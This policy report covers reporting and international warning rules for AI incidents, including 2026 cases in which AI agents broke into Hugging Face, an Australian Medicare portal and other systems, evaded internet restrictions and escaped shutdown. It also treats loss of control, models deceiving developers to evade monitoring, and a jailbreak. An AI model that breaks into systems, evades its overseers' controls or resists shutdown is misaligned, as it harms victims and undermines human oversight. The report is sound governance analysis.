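| Grok images | US | Unknown | Many | Victims and other users | xAI and X; some governments blocked access | Not applicable; the harm was public |

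No government is known to have stopped one of these agents while it was running. Hugging Face and WorkOS removed the intruders from their own systems, and OpenAI shut down its agents. The Australian government closed the portal almost three months after the agent had used it. This removed a weakness that another attacker could have exploited, but it did not contain the original incident.

Seven cases are too few to show how often any of this happens, and they are not a representative sample. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, so the table contains only a small part of one company's record. OpenAI was also spending more than $500,000 a day to search its old data for such incidents, and a company that searches less will find fewer of them and look safer.

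All the identified developers are American. Chinese developers may have had no comparable incidents, or may not have disclosed them. Either way, the record contains no evidence of how quickly Beijing would pass on a warning, or whether Washington would believe it.

### The pauses that followed

OpenAI stopped the hacking tests and, on 25 July, halted all training and use of the research model most responsible for the Hugging Face attack. In August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

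A second pause followed in September, when OpenAI said it would suspend other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. News reports differ on the reason. The Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) links the decision to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) links it to a new incident on 20 September, in which an agent in training reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

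These were the companies' own decisions, and they show that a developer can stop work on a frontier model within days. They are weaker evidence that a developer will stop when it should. OpenAI had chosen to continue testing after the June alert, and resumed within two days of the July alert, when a pause might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The September incident also happened after OpenAI had announced tighter controls. Foreign governments had no formal part in deciding when the tests should stop or restart, although the next victim could be in any of their countries.

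### What would have shortened the delays

In the Medicare incident, 88 days passed between the breach and the closing of the portal, counted in Australian dates. For the first 54 days, OpenAI had not recorded the breach. For the next 29, OpenAI knew about it but Australia didn't. The last five days came after the email arrived. Shortening each period would have required a different measure.

No reporting rule, national or global, could have made OpenAI report something it had not noticed. The first 54 days would have been shorter only if OpenAI had monitored its agents as they worked or Services Australia had spotted the intrusion in its own logs. Either was possible without an international agreement. Governments could require developers to monitor agents during training, but until they do, Australia can improve detection on public websites by itself. This would also help against attackers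 who do not intend to report themselves.

A duty to notify could have prevented most of the 29-day delay that followed. If Australian law had required OpenAI to give notice within three days of discovery, the email would have arrived in mid-August and the portal might have closed almost four weeks sooner. During those weeks, anyone else who found the weakness could have exploited it. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said the usual time between the discovery of a software weakness and its use in an attack had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours.

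Australia has some power to enforce such a duty because OpenAI does business there and sent an executive to answer its parliament's questions. A smaller country might have less success. An American law could help by requiring developers to warn foreign victims directly, or US officials to pass on what they learned. Such a law would have covered every developer identified in these cases, so a global rule would have added little. A global rule would be more valuable if the next developer were Chinese, or if the US government preferred to keep an incident secret.

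A direct contact would have helped most in the last five days. If OpenAI had telephoned a round-the-clock desk at the Signals Directorate, technicians could have started checking the portal on 10 September. Staff there would also have needed instructions to tell the AI Safety Institute and ministers, who waited nine days even though they worked for the same government. A contact would have saved at most five of the 88 days in this case, but in an attack still under way, those five days could matter most.

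In the Hugging Face incident, the companies were already in contact. OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, but neither company made the connection until 20 July, when Hugging Face reported that it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. If the companies had compared technical records in their first conversation, they might have found the link up to three days earlier. OpenAI could then have stopped the agents before they took over part of OpenAI's network on 19 July.

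A reporting duty on large developers might not have helped WorkOS or the Spanish organisation. An independent researcher ran the agent in the WorkOS incident, and the Spanish authority's account leaves open who was behind the other. WorkOS got its explanation after announcing the breach, which gave the researcher a reason to come forward. Victims who announce an incident early can therefore help find its source, even when they don't know whom to contact.

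## National and bloc rules for reporting and emergency action

Australia is only now preparing to make AI companies report incidents. The EU and California already do, New York will from January 2027, and China has brought AI into its national emergency planning. Most of these rules apply only once an incident has caused serious harm, so they would not have covered much of what happened in 2026. The reports also tend to go to officials who can't switch the model off.

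### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act has one reporting duty for AI systems in sensitive uses and another for the most capable general-purpose models. Under Article 3(49), an incident is serious only if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment, so a near miss does not count.

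Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts emergency patients or job applicants. The provider must report an incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices product safety, in the country where it happened. In some cases the report goes instead to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report as soon as it finds a likely link between the system and the harm, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure. The limit may be longer for a death than for disrupted infrastructure because it can take a medical investigation before anyone suspects the software.

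A provider may send an incomplete report and finish it later. Under such a rule, OpenAI could not have justified its delay in the Medicare case by saying it wanted more facts first.

The act required the Commission to publish guidance on these duties by 2 August 2025. The Commission released a draft, with a template for reports, on 26 September, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty partly as an early-warning system that lets authorities spot dangerous patterns. Under the draft, if nobody knows where an incident took place, the provider reports to the country where the deployer, the organisation using the system, has its business, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. But an agent that breaks into a network may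 have no deployer in Europe.

Article 73 has had little to apply to so far. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for some of them. Even then, makers of medical devices will use Article 73 only for breaches of fundamental rights, because medical-device law has its own reporting rules for injuries and deaths. A count of patients harmed by AI will need both sets of reports.

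The duty for general-purpose models matters more at present. Article 55 applies to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their providers must report serious incidents and possible fixes to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, as appropriate, to national authorities. A voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines for these reports. Companies that sign it have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

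For other harms, the reporting deadline can be as long as 15 days. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that companies must update the authorities every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and public databases, and give outsiders a way to report them. The researchers who found the German wiki could have used such a channel.

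The five-day rule goes further than Article 3(49), which does not mention cybersecurity breaches. It is the EU AI rule most likely to lead to a break-in being reported before anyone gets hurt. A company that has not signed the Code must show that it complies with the act in some other way, and could argue that a break-in without serious harm is not a serious incident.

The Code is also meant to make reporting less risky for companies. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. It asks companies to keep records before an incident occurs, because relevant information may be scattered or overwritten by the time they notice it. OpenAI had that problem when it could not tell whose images its agents had posted.

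### California, New York and Washington

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The law reserves this term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
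- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can arise before anyone is harmed. The developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering an incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally, which gives California some information about models that are not on the market.

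New York's RAISE Act is nearly identical to California's law, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, but sets a general reporting deadline of 72 hours. It also allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in mid-2026. An executive order of December 2025 targeted state AI laws, but in general only Congress can override them. So the state rules stand for now, though a federal law could replace them with stronger or weaker ones.

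The White House has relied on voluntary promises instead. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. An auditor may find out months later that a company's controls failed, which is useful for learning from an incident but too late to contain it.

### China and Britain

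China deals with AI incidents through its general emergency system. In February 2025 the government listed "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases in its National Emergency Response Plan. The Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI services. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

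The guidelines are not binding, but binding rules require many public AI services to register and pass a security assessment before launch. General cybersecurity rules also require network operators to report more serious incidents within hours. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* finds that the AI rules mostly target harmful content and security problems, and urges regulators to also require tests for catastrophic risks.

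China's response to OpenClaw in early 2026 shows how its system can work. The open-source AI agent had spread quickly through technology companies and local governments. The national computer emergency team warned that it might misread an instruction and delete emails or core production data, and regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. They didn't need a developer's report to do this, and they could not have relied on a developer to switch OpenClaw off because it was open-source. But the restrictions covered bodies that the state already controls, which are easier to reach than millions of private users.

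Britain has no comparable reporting law for AI developers. It relies on existing regulators and on AISI's voluntary tests. A British hospital that was hacked would report it under data-protection or cybersecurity law, whether the hacker was a person or an AI agent.

### One break-in under all these rules

Suppose a Californian developer's AI agent breaks into a hospital's network in Porto, Portugal, in February 2027. It copies staff passwords and leaves. No patient is hurt and no appointment is cancelled. The agent runs on a model that the developer already sells in Europe, and the developer has signed the Code of Practice. The developer discovers the break-in nine days later, on 15 February, when the hospital still hasn't noticed it.

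| Rules | Is there a duty to report? | Latest date | Recipient | What the authorities could do with a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | No; the agent is not a high-risk system, and the main duties start later | None | National market surveillance authority | Restrict or withdraw a system on the national market |
| AI Act, Article 55, and the Code | Yes, if the breach counts as serious | 20 February | AI Office | Demand information or access to the model; restrict or recall it in the EU |
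| EU cybersecurity law | Only for the hospital, if the incident is significant | 24 hours after the hospital learns of it | Portugal's cybersecurity authorities | Help the hospital, or order it to improve its security |
| EU data-protection law | Only for the hospital, if people's data are at risk | 72 hours after the hospital learns of it | Portugal's data-protection authority | Order changes to how the hospital handles data |
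| California's SB 53 | No; nobody is injured | None | Office of Emergency Services | Pass the report on; the attorney general can seek fines for violations |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably not, for the same reason | None | State authorities | Seek fines for violations |
| China's and Britain's rules | No; the incident did not affect either country | None | None | Nothing |

The developer can lawfully keep the matter to itself until 20 February. The hospital's deadlines do not start until the hospital finds out. Anyone who obtains the passwords can use them in the meantime.

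Even on 20 February, an official in Brussels may be the first to hear, because the Code calls for reports to national authorities only where appropriate. None of these AI rules requires the developer to call the hospital. California's emergency office receives no report, although the developer is in the state. The federal government receives none either, unless Congress has passed a reporting law by then or the company volunteers the information.

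A more dangerous break-in would not necessarily trigger more reports. Even if the agent were still in the network and able to stop the pumps that give patients their drugs, California's 24-hour rule might not apply. The rule covers only critical safety incidents, and a loss of control counts as one only after it has caused death or injury. The developer would probably call someone anyway, though SB 53 does not clearly require it.

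If a patient died, the developer would have to tell California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if others were still in danger. Under the Code, it would have to tell the AI Office within 10 days.

The outcome could also be worse for Europe if the agent ran on an unreleased research model, because the developer could then argue that the AI Act did not apply. Most of the agents' activity in the Hugging Face attack ran on such a model.

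### Receiving a report and being able to act

The AI Office would be the best informed of these authorities, and it has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that from that date the Commission can demand information, gain access to models and order recalls. These powers suit a product that Europeans are using, but they would do much less about an agent that runs in California and enters European networks from there. The agent could keep running even if the developer withdrew the model from every customer in the EU.

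The US government showed in June that it could have a model withdrawn worldwide in an evening, but it acted because an American company had told it about a jailbreak. No general federal rule required the company to do so. The strongest duty to report is owed to an authority in Brussels, but the authority with the most direct power to stop an American model is in Washington, so somebody has to pass the information from Brussels to Washington.

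Time limits can also make a power less useful. Under Article 73, a market surveillance authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. Seven days is reasonable for faulty recruitment software but far too slow for an AI agent moving through a hospital's network.

To protect evidence, the same article requires a provider to tell the authorities before it investigates by altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. During an attack, the provider may need to change the system immediately, so authorities should be able to take its call at night.

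When the Code appeared in July 2025, the experts who had chaired the drafting of its safety chapter asked the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team working on the act to 200. They had written the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the act's computing threshold within a few years. Unless the Commission raises the threshold or otherwise narrows the duties, its staff could spend much of their time on reports about models no longer at the frontier.

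### A proposal to report broken safety claims

A US law modelled on *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* would treat the Porto break-in differently. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. One claim might be that the model can't help a technically skilled person who is not a security expert to find and exploit software flaws. The evidence might be a trial in which such people did no better with the model than without it. After release, any event that weakened a claim in the case would be an incident.

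This definition should make decisions faster. To apply the OECD's concept of a hazard, someone must judge whether an event could plausibly lead to harm, and an engineer at an AI company may not know whether an attack on a water plant could. Comparing the event with a sentence the company has already written is easier, though it can still be difficult.

It also catches near misses, as reporting in the nuclear industry already does. In 2024 an American power station reported that a containment barrier had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of an imminent meltdown.

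The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident, through an emergency telephone line or a mailbox that staff watch at all hours. American laboratories have the same limit when certain organisms escape containment, and limits for nuclear operators range from one to 24 hours. The agency would then coordinate containment. In the paper's example, an attacker uses a model to write convincing phishing emails to employees of an electricity grid operator. The developer blocks the attacker and calls the agency six hours after finding out. The agency warns the grid operator, checks whether the attack has gone ahead and gives the attacker's details to the police.

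Twenty days later, with the danger over, the agency looks for the cause. It gets access to the model and the full record of the attacker's prompts and the model's answers, and discovers a new jailbreak. It then orders all relevant developers to test their models against similar attacks. This last power may be the most valuable part of the proposal. SB 53 requires each developer to follow its own safety framework, but it gives officials no comparable power to impose requirements on other developers after one company's failure.

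The proposal has gaps, several of which the paper acknowledges. Developers would have a reason to claim as little as possible, since fewer claims mean fewer incidents. To counter this, the paper proposes that the agency review each case and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The paper does not settle how strong the evidence against a claim must be, who reports when the model is open-weight, or whether the agency would have the technical skill to investigate.

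The largest gap is that the regime applies only from public release, so it would not have covered the research model that attacked Hugging Face. The paper mentions that developers could also write such cases for internal use, and after 2026 there seems little reason for a law to leave that out.

If the developer in the Porto case had claimed that its agents would not enter other people's systems without permission, it would have to notify the US agency by 16 February, even if no one had been injured. That is four days before the Code's deadline in Brussels. The agency could order the developer to contain the agent if Congress gave it that power as well as a coordinating role. But the proposal is for a domestic regime and would not require anyone to tell Portugal.

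### How the EU handles a large cyberattack

Suppose the stolen passwords also let the agent into hospitals in Spain and Germany, and wards begin to close. The EU has a procedure for this, which *A Blueprint for Collaborative Cybersecurity Operations Centres* (Fysarakis, Mavroeidis and colleagues, 2022) describes at three levels.

The first level is technical. Each member state has at least one computer security incident response team, or CSIRT. The three countries' teams would share what they know through the CSIRTs Network, which also includes the team that protects the EU's own institutions. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports the network. The teams already have STIX, a common machine-readable format for describing attacks. If the developer sent the teams the agent's internet addresses in that format, hospitals across Europe could start blocking those addresses the same day.

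EU-CyCLONe, a network of national officials who manage cyber crises, sits above the technical teams. The officials turn the technical findings into an overview of what is failing and where, and prepare decisions for ministers. A document called the Cyber Blueprint sets out who does what. Under EU law, an incident is large-scale if it overwhelms one member state or significantly affects at least two, so the hospital case would probably qualify.

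These arrangements cover AI when it causes a cyber incident. The legal definition depends on whether something has compromised data or services, regardless of whether a criminal or an AI agent did it. The arrangements do not cover a chatbot that helps someone make a biological weapon, or a model that has escaped its developer's control but not yet damaged anything.

The act's reporting articles also don't require anyone to connect the hospitals' reports, which go to the CSIRTs, with the developer's report, which goes to the AI Office. The CSIRTs would know that three hospitals were under attack, and the AI Office would know whose agent was attacking them. Hugging Face and OpenAI took three days to make a similar connection even though they were in contact with each other. The Commission could fix much of this without new legislation by having the AI Office alert the CSIRTs Network whenever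 a developer reports a break-in.

Even a perfect procedure would protect only the hospitals. The EU would still need the developer or the US government to stop the agent.

### Comparing 24 countries

The most detailed attempt to compare national preparations is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. The report assesses 24 countries using 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. It groups the answers under 22 indicators and gives each country one of five grades on each indicator. The top two grades mean that a country has "relatively stable arrangements". By design, the report gives no overall scores or ranking.

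| Indicator | Countries with relatively stable arrangements, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Spotting and monitoring risks | 16 |
| Emergency response, recovery and review | About 40% |
| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | 7 |
| Incident reporting and sharing of near misses | 6 |
| Controls on deployment | 5 |

Countries are much better at watching for risks than at acting on them. On deployment controls, the measure most relevant to emergency powers, only five countries earned one of the top two grades. Those grades required, among other things, arrangements for suspending or withdrawing an AI system and a public record of having suspended, withdrawn or restricted one since 2024. For incident reporting, six countries had an official channel, a legal duty to report and a record of handling real cases.

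High-income countries did better overall. The lowest income group contained only Egypt, Ethiopia and India, which are too few and too varied to show much about poorer countries in general.

The method has some serious weaknesses as a guide to how well a country would respond to an incident. The researchers used only public information up to 31 August 2026 and recorded a "no" wherever they found no evidence, so a country that keeps its emergency plans secret looks unprepared. The grades also don't measure how quickly anyone responds or whether the response works, so well-written plans and one exercise can make a country look ready. Researchers in Beijing led the writing, and China was one of the countries graded, although the co-leads and contributors included people from other countries.

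The researchers also excluded general cybersecurity and data-protection rules unless they mentioned AI. This makes sense for a survey of AI governance, but in the Porto case only the excluded rules would require the incident to be reported to a Portuguese authority by a fixed deadline. The assessment may therefore understate how well some countries could cope with an attack by an AI agent.

The choice of countries is another limitation. The sample includes only three EU members, France, Germany and Italy, and leaves out Ireland and Malaysia, whose data centres might have to disconnect a runaway model.

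## Warning other countries and deciding when an incident is international

Only seven of those 24 countries had relatively stable arrangements for cross-border warnings and joint exercises. States have long had a legal duty to warn each other about dangerous outbreaks and nuclear accidents, but they have no equivalent duty for AI incidents. The outbreak and nuclear systems show what such a duty can achieve and how states evade it.

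### Warnings about disease and radiation

The members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the current International Health Regulations in 2005. Each country must have an office that reports dangerous outbreaks to the WHO. When something worrying happens, officials answer four questions from Annex 2 of the regulations:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
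- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If officials answer yes to any two of the questions, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. For smallpox, wild polio, new subtypes of human influenza and SARS, officials skip the questions and always report. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, consider this the most mature international system for reporting incidents. They stress that a country doesn't have to confirm the cause before it reports.

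Each country still makes the assessment itself and decides how to treat patients and whether to close schools. The WHO's director-general decides whether the event is an international emergency. But the WHO can only recommend measures to governments, and it can't punish a country that reports late.

In December 2019 the WHO learned of the first known COVID-19 cases from a notice on the website of Wuhan's health authority, not from a notification by the Chinese government. It had to ask China for details, and declared an emergency on 30 January 2020. Countries can also suffer for reporting promptly. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021, and within days many governments had banned flights from southern Africa. Countries that expect such treatment have a reason to delay reporting while they run more tests.

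The international system for reporting nuclear accidents began after the Soviet Union failed to warn other countries about the Chernobyl explosion of 26 April 1986. It said nothing in public until workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout two days later. Five months after the accident, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. A member must give notice if radioactive material from an accident could cross a border and affect safety in another country. Gomez and colleagues point out that this duty depends on whether the effects could spread, not on how severe the accident is at home. The seven-level severity scale, introduced four years later, is for informing the public and doesn't determine whether a state must give notice.

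The convention requires a state to report a nuclear accident "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours. The state must say what happened, where and when, and give other countries information that helps them limit the damage. It remains in charge of the reactor and the clean-up. States can choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope, but no state reported an accident. Scientists traced the release to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear plant, but Russia denied responsibility.

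In both nuclear cases, outsiders could at least measure the fallout. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign server may leave only a few odd log entries, and in the Medicare case Australian officials missed them. A duty to warn about AI incidents would therefore depend even more on the honesty of the developer's government and on whether that government knew about the incident.

### Eight criteria for escalation

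Gomez and colleagues have tried to write something like Annex 2 for AI. They collected 27 possible criteria from AI laws, incident databases and the rules of other fields, and settled on eight. Someone assessing an incident works through these in order and reaches one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means mobilising other countries, "alert" means sending them information or offering support, and "discard" means that no international action is needed.

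1. Was AI a cause? The assessor records high, medium or low confidence. A doubtful case stays in the process while someone gathers more evidence.
2. Is the system in scope? Many laws exclude military systems, but this framework excludes nothing.
3. Does the incident need immediate escalation? Expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, an uncontained leak of a dangerous model's weights and loss of control all qualify. Control counts as lost if the developer can't confirm that it is able to correct the system or shut it down.
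4. Is it part of a pattern? The assessor counts incidents together if they have a common cause and happened close together. The window is about 30 days for a technical cause, such as the same model. It is about 60 days for a similar use or group of users, and about 90 days for the same behaviour in different models.
5. Has it caused severe harm? The assessor checks ten categories, from physical harm to privacy, and escalates if any of them reaches level 4 ("severe") or level 5 ("catastrophic") on a five-level scale.
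6. Does containing it require other countries? Confirmed harm in two or more countries leads to escalation. So does harm that is still spreading along a path that crosses borders, if containment requires action abroad or the harm is irreversible. If neither is true, the outcome is an alert.
7. Does an incident that is already contained have permanent effects in other countries? If so, escalate.
8. Did a near miss reveal a danger elsewhere? The outcome is an alert if the harm would have reached level 4 or 5 and the same failure could affect other developers or countries.

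The pattern criterion draws on EU financial rules, which require banks to check every month for related computer failures over the previous six months. A single AI company can reliably spot only technical causes. If chatbots from three companies all began encouraging users' delusions, someone with data from all three would have to link the cases.

The criterion on permanent effects uses a number, D, for the share of the change that nobody can reverse, from 0 (fully recoverable) to 1 (fully permanent). The assessor estimates D separately for each of the four layers of recovery: containment, control, the technology and society. If someone has poisoned a model's training data, blocking the source may contain the incident, so D is near 0 for containment. D may be much higher for the technology, because only expensive retraining would remove the effect. If the developer has permanently lost control,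 D is 1 for control, the technology and society.

Nobody will know D on the first day, so the assessor uses the worst value that fits the first reports and revises it later. This follows an argument from environmental economics that when damage may be permanent and its size is uncertain, it is worth keeping options open until better information arrives. The same caution makes sense for a government that receives an unclear warning, provided it can easily stand down later.

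### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten real incidents:

- They escalated five: the espionage campaign that used Claude Code; the sexualised Grok images, which users made at a rate of about 6,700 an hour at the peak; psychological harm to chatbot users; an influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence; and a network of websites that seeded Russian propaganda in AI training data.
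- They gave alerts for two. In one, researchers needed less than three minutes to get into an exposed database with about 1.5 million login tokens for AI agents. In the other, an AI agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code.
- They discarded three: an alleged ricin plot in India in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI, the Israeli military's reported use of AI to choose targets, and OpenAI's alleged failure to tell police about a user's violent conversations before a school shooting in Canada.

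The totals make the results look clearer than they are. The team discarded the military case, which would probably have been the most severe of the ten, because of an exclusion for military systems, although the written criteria contain no exclusions. The paper also gives two explanations for the Grok result. In one passage the combined harm crossed the severity threshold, but in another it never reached level 4 and the incident was escalated because it spread across borders. The paper itself calls the severity test essentially non-functional for psychological harm and manipulation.

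The two Russian cases overlap because both draw on the same entry in an incident database. The same team also designed the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the outcomes. Although the exercise is good evidence of where the questions are hard to answer, it does little to show that different governments would answer them the same way.

From the exercise and a comparison with existing laws, the team identified four reasons why reporting rules miss incidents. One is that many rules require a report only after harm is confirmed, and the developer may never see the harm. If thieves copy a model's weights, for example, the developer sees the theft but not what the thieves do next. Another is that rules tend to treat incidents separately, so thousands of minor harms with a common cause may never count as a serious incident.

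Some thresholds use legal terms that are hard to apply quickly. Under the EU's AI Act, an engineer may have to decide whether an event infringes "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". Other rules are written for single events and don't suit continuous harm. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A permanent international alert about this would soon become meaningless. Banks deal with constant fraud by raising the alarm when losses rise well above the usual level. AI companies could do the same, but they would first have to agree on what to count.

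### Checking the account of California's law

The paper's main American example is SB 53, California's reporting law. Its criticism of the law is largely right, but at one point it mixes up two definitions and says that developers must report a theft of model weights that leads to death, injury or property damage. The reporting duty covers only death or bodily injury, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. The property wording is in a separate part of the law, on reports by employees, as FindLaw's copy of the Labor Code shows.

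The paper also says that the death of one person falls far below the law's thresholds. That is true only of the definition of catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. As the paper acknowledges elsewhere, a single death is enough if it results from a loss of control or from stolen weights. The paper says that the Claude Code espionage crossed a red line under SB 53, but it is unclear which one, since the paper describes no death, injury or damage on that scale.

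These corrections mostly strengthen the case against the law. Thieves could copy a frontier model's weights and use them to cause $900 million in damage, and the developer might have no duty to report it if nobody was hurt.

The statute also does little to warn other countries. California officials may pass a report to the state legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government, after considering trade secrets and national security. The statute doesn't list foreign governments as recipients. Its 24-hour rule for threats to life doesn't limit developers to notifying American authorities, but it doesn't clearly require them to notify foreign ones.

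### The criteria applied to Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI's agents were still running, and neither company knew that those agents were responsible. The table gives the answers the public facts now support and what responders could have known that day.

| Criterion | Answer from the facts now public | What responders could have known on 16 July |
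|---|---|---|
| AI as a cause | Yes | Hugging Face knew this, but not whose model it was |
| In scope | Yes | The same |
| Immediate escalation | Probably yes; OpenAI had not confirmed that it could stop the agents | Very little; OpenAI didn't know its agents were the attackers |
| Part of a pattern | Probably; an OpenAI agent had entered the Medicare portal 23 days before the attack | Nothing about Medicare; OpenAI found that breach in August |
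| Severe harm | Probably not | Probably the same |
| Other countries needed for containment | An alert; the agents could reach computers abroad, but only OpenAI had to act | That the attacker might still be active somewhere |
| Permanent effects abroad | None known | None known |
| Near miss with wider relevance | Possibly; tests at Anthropic and Google had similar faults | Nothing about those tests |

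The outcome depends on how strictly the assessor reads the question about control. OpenAI could presumably have stopped the tests on 16 July if it had realised it needed to. But the criterion requires confirmed ability, and OpenAI found a related model still running on 29 July, after it thought it had shut them all down. Escalation therefore seems right. A more lenient assessor would reach an alert at the sixth criterion.

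Either way, foreign governments should have heard something, but nobody could tell them. Hugging Face knew about the attack but could not answer the question about control, and OpenAI had no reason to ask it. Once OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, every government could read about it in the news. A formal alert would then have been useful mainly for its technical details, which might have prompted Australia to search its logs for OpenAI's agents.

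The Medicare breach shows a gap in the criteria. The harm was minor, affected one country and had stopped spreading, so an assessor who examined the breach alone on 12 August, when OpenAI had just recorded it, would probably have discarded it. Yet only an American company knew about the breach, and only an Australian agency could close the portal. The sixth criterion counts the countries where harm has occurred. It should also cover cases where the victim and the developer are in different countries, and those cases should trigger an alert.

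The case might have qualified for escalation under the pattern criterion if the assessor had grouped it with the Hugging Face attack, because the two together involved harm in two countries, which is enough. But it seems odd for Australia's right to a warning to depend on a break-in at an American company.

The framework also doesn't specify who makes the decision or who receives it. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado's shorter account of the work, lists mapping who can see which data at each stage of an incident as one of the next steps. For the Hugging Face attack, such a map would have shown that the answers were split between two companies and that no government had them.

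### The channel between the United States and China

The US and China, which have authority over nearly all frontier developers, have begun to set up a way to warn each other. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would create a protocol on AI, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Before the next talks, the US suggested asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves", as Chen reported for Reuters.

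On 20 September, after meeting China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, Bessent said the US had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) notes that China's state news agency said only that the two men had discussed AI. On 25 September, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the US announced that the two countries had agreed on an incident channel and further talks, according to Axios.

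The public accounts don't set out what would trigger a warning. The experts interviewed by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, expected different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely one was an AI agent getting into websites or other internet systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

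If an American agent had broken into a Chinese statistics portal the way OpenAI's agent got into Australia's, Triolo's trigger would have required a warning, but Chan's would not. Triolo's could also produce a great many warnings, since OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations about its agents. A workable compromise might be to report every cross-border break-in in a weekly list, and to telephone at once if the agent is still active or could endanger lives.

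Staffing is also unsettled. Triolo thinks the channel will need its own technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. According to Brookings, talks between the two countries in Geneva in 2024 stalled because political officials and technical experts had no suitable counterparts on the other side. An incident channel could fail in the same way if an American engineer called with a list of internet addresses and reached a diplomat who didn't know what to do with them. The most serious warnings also need to reach national leaders. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

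The announcements describe how one government would notify the other, but not what the recipient would have to do. Suppose China reported that an American AI agent was attacking its hospitals. Requiring US officials to acknowledge the message would achieve little if they could then ignore it. A more useful rule would also require them to ask American developers within hours whether the agent was theirs, and to send China the answer even if it was no. Neither country would have to reveal how its models work.

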